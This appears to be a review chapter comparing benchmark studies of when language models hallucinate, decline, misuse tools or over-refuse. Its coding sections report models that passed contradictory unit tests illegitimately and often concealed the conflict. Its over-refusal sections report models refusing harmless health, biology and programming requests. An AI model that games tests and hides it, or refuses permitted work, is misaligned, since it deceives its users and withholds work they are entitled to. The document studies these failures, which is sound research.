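Haiku looks almost twice as reliable as Opus by the test's own rate, but its definite answers were more likely to be wrong. *HalluHard* uses a measure closer to the last row, and it also ranks Opus as more reliable than Haiku. The different definitions don't fully explain why the two tests' rankings differ, because *HalluHard* also used a newer Opus and a very different kind of question.

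Haiku's low rate is still meaningful. When it didn't answer a question correctly, it usually declined instead of giving a wrong answer, and it did so more often than the larger models in its family, which is the opposite of hypothesis (a). A model that knows less should decline more questions overall, but this comparison covers only the questions each model failed to answer correctly.

In September 2026, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B followed at 12% and 13%. With only about one billion parameters, MiniCPM5-1B can hardly know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, which would have been most of the test. This makes it similar to the silent model in the earlier example.

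Among open models, size predicts accuracy better than it predicts caution. In the first results, the most accurate were larger models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, because its hallucination rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time.

### A worked example from late 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores fell as a result, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The company publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, which suggests that models gained little from having seen the public ones.

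At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Fable's net score was 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly (68 − 46). It did not give a correct answer to 32% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 69% (22 ÷ 32). Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 65% and 73%.

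Gemini 4 Carbon had a published hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its net score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on about 5%, and declined or gave partial answers on the rest. Fable therefore gave more correct answers, but usually gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. On the mechanics problems, by contrast, Fable 5.1 rejected 27 of the 30 impossible versions. A model's readiness to decline one kind of task is evidently a poor predictor of its readiness to decline another.

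Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. But its net score was not among the three highest, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, Fable scores about 68 − 22λ per 100 questions and Carbon about 59 − 5λ. Fable scores higher only when λ is below roughly 0.5, as might be the case for someone who checks every answer anyway. At λ = 3, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

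## Documents and tools that lack what the task needs

A model asked about an obscure fact can draw only on its memory. Many developers address this by supplying documents, such as a shop's returns policy or a set of search results, and telling the model to answer only from them, a method they call retrieval-augmented generation. The model then has to judge whether the text supports an answer, regardless of what it remembers from training.

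### Questions that a passage no longer answers

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, which shares its name with a separate biology benchmark, tested this judgement by damaging questions that models could already answer. They began with 100 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage, that every leading model in the study had answered correctly. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage to introduce one of six flaws:

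- **Ambiguity:** the question has more than one plausible reading.
- **Contradiction:** the passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- **Missing information:** the question asks for a chief executive's name, which the passage leaves out.
- **False premise:** the question concerns a company's "Mars division", which does not exist.
- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for a city's average income, but the passage gives only two people's salaries.
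- **Opinion or prediction:** the question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the passage gives only their dimensions.

One original question asked when the East India Company took control of India, and the expected answer was 1611. The altered question asks only about "the company", and the altered passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, so the model can't tell which company the user means. (The original has a weakness too. Its passage says that the company gained a foothold in 1611, which is not the same as taking control.)

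Each flaw comes in three strengths. A model should answer despite a mild flaw but decline when the flaw is moderate or severe. Four models wrote the altered versions, and all four had to approve a version before it entered the test. A human expert then checked a sample of 180 and accepted 93.1%. The final set has 536 questions that a model should answer and 1,064 that it should decline. A second set has 1,506 questions, each with several documents.

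Muhamed and colleagues prompted models either to answer or to return a code giving the reason for declining. Their main score, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal as correct only if the code matches the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one passage, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on that harder set, at 47.4%.

### Detecting a gap and naming it

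A model can detect that something is wrong with a text but give the wrong reason. Refusal accuracy counts this as a failure, just like making up an answer. The researchers' averages, which appear to cover the nine leading models, show the two failures separately.

| Flaw | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: declined for the right reason | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: declined for the right reason |
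|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 12% | 83% | 44% | 42% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |
| False premise | 4% | 53% | 12% | 53% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 8% | 53% | 3% |
| Opinion or prediction | 10% | 50% | 33% | 26% |

When a single passage had the wrong level of detail, models declined 94% of the time but gave the right reason in only 8% of cases. They usually replied that information was missing. That is a fair description when, for example, the passage gives two salaries and the question asks for a city-wide average, and the difference between the two reasons would matter little to a user. Refusal accuracy, which also depends on the reason given, therefore understates how often models decline when they should.

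Weighted by the number of questions of each kind, these averages imply that models missed about 14% of the refusals they should have made with one passage and about 35% with several documents. They also declined about 34% of the answerable questions with one passage and 46% with several. Youden's J therefore falls from about 0.5 to 0.2, which means that extra documents made models worse at telling which questions to refuse, not just more or less cautious. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this partly to interference from irrelevant passages. For example, a passage about a "charging foul" in sport misled models on a question about credit charges.

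When given one passage, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Its J is therefore below 0.36, worse than the average for the leading models. Across models, the two error rates were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.78), so models that missed fewer refusals tended to decline more answerable questions.

The 60% figure probably overstates how often GPT-4o would over-refuse in ordinary use, because every answerable question in the test contains a mild flaw. A model might decline a financial question about "banks" because the word has another meaning, even though the passage makes the intended one clear. The prompt also presented refusal as a normal option and listed the codes for it. On Góral and colleagues' sums, where the prompt required an answer of A or B, the same model almost never declined. GPT-4o's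 level of caution therefore seems to vary from task to task.

### Size and grounded answers

The results by size are mixed. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, although accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly. OLMo-2, an open family from 1 to 32 billion parameters, improved its refusal accuracy from 5.1% to 19.3%. The older Qwen1.5 family stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, even though its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4B and 7B.

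Some of this supports hypothesis (a), that stronger models decline more often when nothing valid exists. But a small model that declined with the wrong code, or no code, would score zero, so low refusal accuracy doesn't show that it answered. Among commercial models, Claude 4 Sonnet beat the higher-tier Claude 4 Opus when given one passage. Letting Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens before replying raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

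These models date from 2025 or earlier. Strong models also don't all share GPT-4o's extreme caution. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, GPT-5 rarely abstained on one set of unanswerable questions.

### How a tool call works

A document is fixed, but a tool lets a model look up new information or change something outside the conversation. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) describe the usual arrangement. In the online shop, it would work like this:

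1. The developer gives the model a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and some input fields, which programmers call parameters. An order tracker might have one field, for the order number.
2. A customer asks where order 5512 is.
3. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tracker and puts 5512 in its field.
4. The shop's software intercepts this text and runs the tracker. The model can't run anything itself.
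5. The software passes the result back to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

At the third step, the model either calls a tool or writes an ordinary reply. If no tool fits, it should write a reply. If the right tool exists but the customer hasn't given an order number, it should reply with a request for the number. A mistake at this step can lead to a wrong action at the next, such as a money transfer when the customer asked for a refund.

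### When every tool is irrelevant

The simplest test offers a model only tools that are irrelevant to the request. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using the method of the widely used Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The top-tier models they tested correctly avoided calling a tool in 80.2% of cases on average, while open models did so in 62.5%.

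This fits hypothesis (a), but the two groups are only a rough guide to capability. The top-tier group included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lowest tier, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6, which are themselves openly released. The open group contained Llama and Qwen models with about 3 to 32 billion parameters, some of them from 2024. The groups therefore differ in age and post-training as well as size.

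The gap might also come partly from a general tendency to use tools less, which this test can't detect. Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests this is possible. They gave models optional tools for school mathematics problems and sorted the problems by whether each model could usually solve them unaided. The top-tier group made 0.53 calls per problem on those a model could usually solve and 0.58 on those it usually got wrong. The open group made 0.86 and 0.93. The top-tier models called tools less often in both cases, and neither group called them much more on the problems its models usually got wrong.

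The top-tier models used the tools better. On the harder problems, access to tools raised their accuracy by an average of 29.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the open models. On problems they could already solve, access to tools lowered accuracy in both groups, by 6.8 and 14.5 points, so an unnecessary call can do harm even when the tool works.

### A Nintendo tool for a PlayStation question

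Models find it much harder to reject a tool with the wrong purpose but the right input fields than a random tool, which usually shares nothing with the request. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games, and its two fields are title and region, both of which the user has supplied. Models often call the tool anyway, although it can't check PlayStation prices.

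The researchers call this structural alignment bias. A request and a tool are structurally aligned when every detail in the request fits one of the tool's fields and every field has a matching detail. To separate structural alignment from relevance, they created groups of tools with identical fields but different purposes, then paired each request with a wrong tool from its group. This produced 5,050 cases from 101 tool templates. No case had a suitable tool, so every call was an error. They tested three Qwen3 models and two models that other developers had built from Llama 3.1 8B for tool use.

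| Model | Wrong calls, random tool | Wrong calls, fields fit | Wrong calls, fields fit and four more added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5 8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool 8B | 0% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

For the last column, the researchers added four more fields to each tool and matching details to each request. The tools were still useless, but the error rate roughly doubled for most models and nearly quadrupled for Watt-Tool.

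The matching fields probably cause the errors. In a version with one extra field per tool, replacing one field with an unrelated one cut Qwen3 8B's rate of wrong calls from 53.4% to 23.2%. Shared wording is a less likely explanation. When Liu and colleagues moved details such as "male" from a field into the tool's description, the tool's text became more similar to the request, but wrong calls became less frequent.

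They also looked for the cause inside the models, which use attention heads to pass information between parts of a text. They found some connections that mattered mainly for checking whether the tool suited the user's goal, and others that mattered mainly for matching details to fields. When the model made a wrong call, the first set had less influence and the second had more. Strengthening the first and weakening the second reduced Qwen3 8B's wrong calls on held-out data from 30.4% to 4.3%. On a general test of tool use, its accuracy fell from 71% to 67% when it needed one tool and rose from 62% to 66% when it needed several at once. The bias therefore seems to come from competition between the two processes, and the model can often detect that the tool doesn't suit the goal.

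This is stretching in the sense of hypothesis (c). The study shows that fairly small models do it often, but it doesn't show that they do it more than large ones. With one extra field, wrong-call rates for Qwen3 were 60.4% at 4 billion parameters, 53.4% at 8 billion, 60.4% at 14 billion and 62.2% at 32 billion. ToolACE and Watt-Tool are the same size and share a parent model, but ToolACE made wrong calls about four times as often when the fields fitted, so their tool-use training must explain most of that difference. The study included no large commercial models, so it can't show whether they have the same weakness.

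On a smaller sample, reasoning before the reply reduced wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for the 14B version. However, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) links stronger reasoning training to more invented tool calls.

The near-zero error rates with random tools are far below Zeng and colleagues' 37.5% for open models. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and BFCL's tools may also resemble the requests more closely than random ones do. Both sets of figures are plausible, but neither can be used to predict how often a model would err with a particular shop's tools, because that depends heavily on how closely the tools resemble what customers ask for.

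### What a model does instead of calling

A model that avoids an irrelevant tool may still invent an answer, such as tomorrow's weather. Zeng and colleagues' scoring would count this reply as correct because it contains no tool call. *When2Call* addresses this by distinguishing four responses: calling a tool, asking for missing details, saying that the request is beyond the available tools, and answering directly. The questions all need live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always invented.

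The mismatches are also subtler than in most earlier tests. In one example, a user asks for students' grades, but the tool retrieves only their records. Of the 3,652 test questions, 1,295 call for a tool, 1,062 for a follow-up question and 1,295 for an admission that the model can't help. For open models, Ross and colleagues wrote out all four responses and recorded which one the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length.

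The table sets these results beside two measures from BFCL: the share of correct calls when a suitable tool exists, and the share of cases in which a model avoided irrelevant tools. "Invented tools" is how often the model chose a tool call on *When2Call* questions that came with no tools.

| Model | Correct calls when a tool fits (BFCL) | Avoids irrelevant tools (BFCL) | *When2Call* accuracy | Invented tools |
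|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.6% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.3% | 36.5% | 46.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.8% | 53.1% | 48.9% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 51.4% | 50.9% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.3% | 61.1% | 49.2% | 23% |

In both families, larger models were much better at calling a suitable tool, but their *When2Call* accuracy hardly changed, and the larger Llama models were worse at avoiding irrelevant tools. For these models, the ability to recognise when no tool would help mostly didn't grow with size, which counts against hypothesis (a). The results don't support hypothesis (b) either, because larger models made more correct calls when a tool was available.

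OpenAI's models fit the tier claim somewhat better. On a 300-question sample of *When2Call*, GPT-4o scored 61.3% and GPT-4o mini 54.2%. When no tools were available, GPT-4o invented them in 26% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 41%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because another model classified the written replies. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher than both on *When2Call*, at 64.3%, but avoided irrelevant tools on BFCL only 35.6% of the time.

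Llama models called tools too readily. Qwen models often avoided calling a tool but rarely admitted that they couldn't help, and instead invented an answer or asked for more details. Asking for details is useless when no tool can act on the reply. For example, a customer might give a shop's assistant an order number and only then learn that the shop can't do what they want.

Ross and colleagues also trained two smaller models on examples of the same kind. Ordinary training on correct responses reduced how often a 4-billion-parameter model invented tools from 16% of cases to 4.3%, but it also made the model too reluctant to call tools, and its rate of correct calls on BFCL fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses gave a better balance. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way invented tools in 1.2% of cases, down from 19%, with no loss in correct calls.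 Its *When2Call* accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 49.2% for Qwen2.5 72B, which had not been trained on such examples.

### Code that cannot pass its tests honestly

A user may give a model that writes software both a specification, which describes what the program should do, and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether it does so. If a test contradicts the specification, no program that follows the specification can pass it. The model should follow the specification, leave the test failing and report the conflict.

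*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapted two coding benchmarks so that no correct program could pass the tests. It used 103 self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software projects from SWE-bench. Each task had one version in which a single test expected a wrong result and another in which two tests contradicted each other. The main prompts told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. A program could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often models did so.

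GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong test. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models passed far fewer of the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong test.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally passed impossible tests more often, the reverse of what hypothesis (a) predicts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were exceptions, passing less often than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer OpenAI models improved less over their predecessors.

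The measure is also biased in favour of weak models. Passing an impossible test takes some programming skill, so a weak model may try to satisfy the faulty test, fail, and get a low rate without having declined anything. Consistent with this, the researchers found that models passed the impossible versions more often when the original task was easy. The results show that stronger models more often pass illegitimately, but not that weaker models more often recognise the conflict and stop. Settling that would require counting the replies that reported the faulty test.

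The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, replacing loose instructions with the strictest ones lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. Stricter wording helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. On those tasks, a formal way to stop and ask for human help worked better for OpenAI's models, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

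### A follow-up with 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used the same idea with newer models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome, each with four tests that match the specification and one that contradicts it. They told models to follow the specification and leave the tests unchanged, but also said a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts, some with a threat of shutdown, a history of criticism or a notice that a human auditor would review the changes.

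| Model | Illegitimate passes | Of these, reports that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

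Because the researchers tested Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash after their planned experiment, they treat those two results as exploratory. The tasks and prompts also differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the rates can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts, so a strong model need not pass impossible tests illegitimately, whatever the overall trend in 2025. But the study offers little evidence about capability tiers. Anthropic was the only maker with two models in it, and neither passed a test illegitimately. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the group, had one of the highest rates of illegitimate passes. The maker, and presumably its post-training, seems to matter more here than capability.

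Few of these passes happened because the model missed the contradiction. GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 read the record of each illegitimate attempt, including GPT-5.6 Sol's own, and both found that the model had recognised the conflict in 97% of cases. The models differed much more in what they told the user. Kimi K3 usually explained the problem and asked for a corrected test, much as Fable 5.1 did with the contradictory gauge. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict, so its user would see every test pass and have no reason to suspect a fault.

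A model's stated attitude also did not predict its behaviour. In a separate set of 200 workplace dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut. The pressure and the auditor's notice had no statistically reliable effect in the planned analysis, which combined all five original models. In exploratory comparisons, however, the notice lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%.

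Ozer and Nti then told all seven models to prioritize the specification over any conflicting test, leave that test failing, and report it. None of the 280 further attempts produced an illegitimate pass. The original prompt had given models a reason to satisfy the tests, because a task counted as accepted only when all of them passed. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from which instruction they followed when two conflicted, since even Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped producing illegitimate passes once told which took priority.

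## Declining when a valid answer exists

Every one of Ozer and Nti's programming tasks contained a faulty test, so a model that always stopped to report a fault would have scored perfectly. Hypothesis (b) is about the opposite case, where a stronger model declines even though a valid answer exists. There is little evidence on this so far. None of the seven best solvers rejected a valid mechanics problem, and larger models left fewer valid words out of their lists. However, GPT-4o declined more than 60% of the questions that were still answerable from a slightly flawed passage.

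A model may decline a valid task because it wrongly detects an obstacle or because the request looks harmful, and these causes need different tests.

### Obstacles that no longer exist

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: should someone who wants their car washed walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chat assistants that the original poster tried suggested walking, which would leave the car behind. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the need to bring the car a hidden constraint, because the question doesn't include it.

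A model that answers "drive" may have noticed the constraint, or it may favour driving as the safer choice. The researchers test this by removing the constraint. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk, so a model that still recommends driving has ruled out a valid option. The model has given an answer, so it hasn't declined, but the same misjudgement could lead a model to decline a task it could do.

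The researchers' first test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts, including 142 with a hidden constraint and 141 rewritten without it. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. An earlier results page, *Leaderboard, probes, and mitigation*, counts a prompt as correct only if all ten replies were right. By that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.5% on prompts with the constraint and 60.3% on those without it. Twelve of the 14 models did worse without the constraint, and the two gpt-oss models did better.

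The figures can't support the conclusion that a leading model is over-cautious. The all-ten rule exaggerates small differences, because a model that is right 95% of the time gets ten out of ten only about 60% of the time. When Li and colleagues counted individual replies instead, the average fell from 84.2% to 73.9%. Only 4 of the 100 pairs they audited differed by a truly minimal edit, so the rewritten versions may have been harder for other reasons. The model that graded the replies had also been told the constraint. In a separate check, another grader with that information marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the constraint was absent.

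Even taken at face value, the results don't show that stronger models are worse at setting a constraint aside. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than most, so its score could drop further, and its 60.3% on the versions without a constraint was still the second-highest.

The researchers therefore built a stricter test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs whose two versions differ by only a few words. In one pair, one version has a couch and the other has a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Ten models then chose between two labelled actions, seven times per version.

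| Model | Applied the constraint when present | Applied it when absent | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
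| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Every model applied an absent constraint more often than it missed a real one, so the models do tend to over-apply constraints. But the results count against hypothesis (b), because the five models that were best at noticing constraints applied absent ones in 12% to 19% of cases, while the other five did so in 23% to 39%. Better discrimination between real and absent constraints reduced both errors. GPT-5.4 fits this pattern less well, since it over-applied constraints more often than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. The test provides little evidence about differences between tiers within one maker's range, because its two Claude models come from different generations. The human figures are also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings determined which pairs entered the test.

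A model that is over-cautious in general can still miss the original kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. A correct answer can also come from a model's general leaning towards one option. In a separate experiment with seven open models, only gpt-oss-120b usually answered "drive" to the car-wash question. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the constraint was enough to make it choose driving.

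### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

The wording of a safe prompt can trigger a refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of asking how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Ordinary questions rarely cause this problem, so researchers have to write or generate borderline ones to study it.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process:

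1. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrote each one as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse.
3. Three further models judged the new requests, and the researchers kept those that a majority considered safe.

The resulting dataset has 80,000 prompts. Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both refused one that asks for legitimate ways to protect assets from discovery. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful requests serves as a check.

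Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models seem to have differed mainly in their threshold for refusing. For example, between the first and last versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo tested, the refusal rate for hard harmless requests fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful requests.

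Model size had no consistent effect. The table gives the share of hard harmless prompts that each model refused.

| Family | Smallest or lowest tier | Middle | Largest or highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 96.2% (Haiku) | 94.4% (Sonnet) | 91.0% (Opus) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84.2% (Flash) | – | 88.0% (Pro) |
| Gemma 2 | 80.0% (9B) | – | 62.0% (27B) |
| Llama 2 | 87.4% (7B) | 91.0% (13B) | 96.0% (70B) |
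| Llama 3 | 69.3% (8B) | – | 37.7% (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.0% (8B) | 3.0% (70B) | 6.0% (405B) |
| Mistral | 13.3% (Small) | 13.9% (Medium) | 9.7% (Large) |
| Qwen1.5 | 39.2% (7B) | 50.7% (32B) | 46.9% (72B) |

In five of the eight families, the largest model refused less than the smallest, contrary to hypothesis (b). Llama 2 seems to support the hypothesis, but on the full set of 80,000 prompts its 70B version refused slightly less than the two smaller ones. Generation mattered far more than size. The refusal rate was 96% for Llama 2 70B and 3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

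Later research suggests that models that refuse harmful requests don't inevitably refuse harmless ones too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmful instructions for a care robot, along with matching harmless ones. The rank correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was only −0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. It should have been strongly negative if caution alone had kept models safe.

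On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both high for Claude models. The results for this pair fit hypothesis (b), although the researchers say the high rates may be a feature of the newest Claude generation.

### Size and maker in health questions

*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct claim in favour of hypothesis (b). It reports that larger frontier models, such as GPT-5 and Llama 4, refuse harmless health questions more often than some smaller or more economical models, such as Qwen3-Next.

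Their method is similar to that of Cui and colleagues. They collected 2,306 harmful health requests, had a model rewrite them as harmless ones, and kept those that at least four of seven moderation models accepted. The final set has 31,920 prompts on subjects such as drug abuse, self-harm and health privacy. They tested 30 models and built a hard set of 1,000 prompts from those that at least ten models refused.

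On the hard set, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Llama 4 Scout 54.5% and Qwen3-Next 0.2%. But these models come from three companies, so differences in training could explain the gaps. Comparing models from the same company gives a fairer test of the effect of size.

| Range | Smaller or lower-tier model | Larger or higher-tier model | Which refused more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.2% (mini) | 66.8% | Smaller |
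| GPT-4.1 | 43.7% (mini) | 48.2% | Larger |
| gpt-oss | 73.3% (20B) | 81.1% (120B) | Larger |
| Claude | 41.4% (Haiku 4.5) | 50.1% (Opus 4.1) | Larger |
| Gemini | 48.7% (2.5 Flash) | 46.9% (3 Pro) | Smaller |
| Llama | 59.5% (3.1 8B) | 51.5% (3.3 70B) | Smaller |
| Mistral | 48.8% (Small 3.2) | 60.8% (Medium 3.1) | Larger |
| Qwen3 | 36.2% (4B) | 32.7% (14B) | Smaller |

The eight comparisons split evenly, and no gap exceeds 12 percentage points. Several of the pairs also compare models from different generations. Llama 4 Scout refused less than the older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so it is a poor example of large models being more cautious.

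A model's maker explains more about how often it refuses than its size does, but models from the same company can also differ widely. Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max refused 0.1% of the hard prompts, while its open Qwen3 14B refused 32.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused far more than GPT-4.1. The choices behind each release therefore seem to matter more than the company or the model's size.

Whether the larger or smaller model refuses more can depend on the subject of the question. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 41.7% of the harmless prompts about medical misinformation, and Haiku 4.5 refused 22.2%. On self-harm, Haiku refused 63.4% and Opus 36.6%. An overall refusal rate doesn't show this reversal, and it would change if the test contained more questions on one subject.

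The rates also depend on which prompts are labelled harmless, and some of those labels are questionable. One prompt labelled harmless asks for a way to reinterpret the colours in magnified skin images so that they support an "illusory" account. Fifteen models refused it, and a careful doctor might also refuse. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over-refusal research, lists the unclear boundary between harmless and harmful requests as an open problem.

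The refusal counts are also imprecise, because a program made them by searching for typical refusal phrases. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had high refusal rates by this count, but a separate model judged that they often gave safe and at least partly useful answers, so some of the replies counted as refusals must have included help. Qwen-Max almost never refused, but the judging model rated only about 70% of its replies as safe and at least partly useful.

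### Refusals that come from a filter

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in biology, where providers are especially careful. In *RefusalBench* (unrelated to Muhamed and colleagues' test of the same name), they gave 19 models 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer. The prompts form 47 groups of three. Within each group, the task stays the same while the protein's source ranges from harmless to potentially dangerous.

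In May 2026, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because a provider may reasonably block work on dangerous proteins. Over-refusal is clearest on the harmless third of the prompts, where Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%.

After adjustment for task type and risk level, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This estimate is imprecise (plausible range about 6 to 78) because it rests on four Anthropic models. Whether a provider was American or Asian made no detectable difference.

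Three makers had models from different tiers in the test:

| Maker | Lower tier, harmless prompts refused | Higher tier, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32.3% (Sonnet 4.6) | 33.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| Google | 0.0% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 3.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OpenAI | 4.3% (GPT-5.4 Mini) | 57.9% (GPT-5.5) |

The OpenAI pair is the strongest evidence for hypothesis (b) in these tests. GPT-5.5 also refused every attempt at a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, while GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11%. On the main prompts, however, GPT-5.5 was no better than GPT-5.4 Mini at separating harmless from dangerous proteins (J of 0.30 compared with 0.38), and mostly had a lower threshold for refusing.

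The threshold for refusing may be set in a separate filter rather than in the model. A commercial service can put a filter in front of a model, usually a program called a classifier that scores each request for signs of danger. If the score is too high, the service can return a standard refusal or pass the request to a different model. The main model may never process the request, in which case the refusal doesn't reflect its judgement. A second filter can check the model's reply before the user sees it.

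Weidener and colleagues suspect that something like this lies behind many of the Anthropic refusals. Of 2,223 refusals in the main test, 2,218 received the same reason label, "safety policy", which suggests a small number of standard messages. Changing the model's general instructions also made little difference. In a smaller experiment with four alternative sets, refusal rates for two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. The researchers therefore treat their result as a measure of each provider's whole service, including any filters, rather than the model alone.

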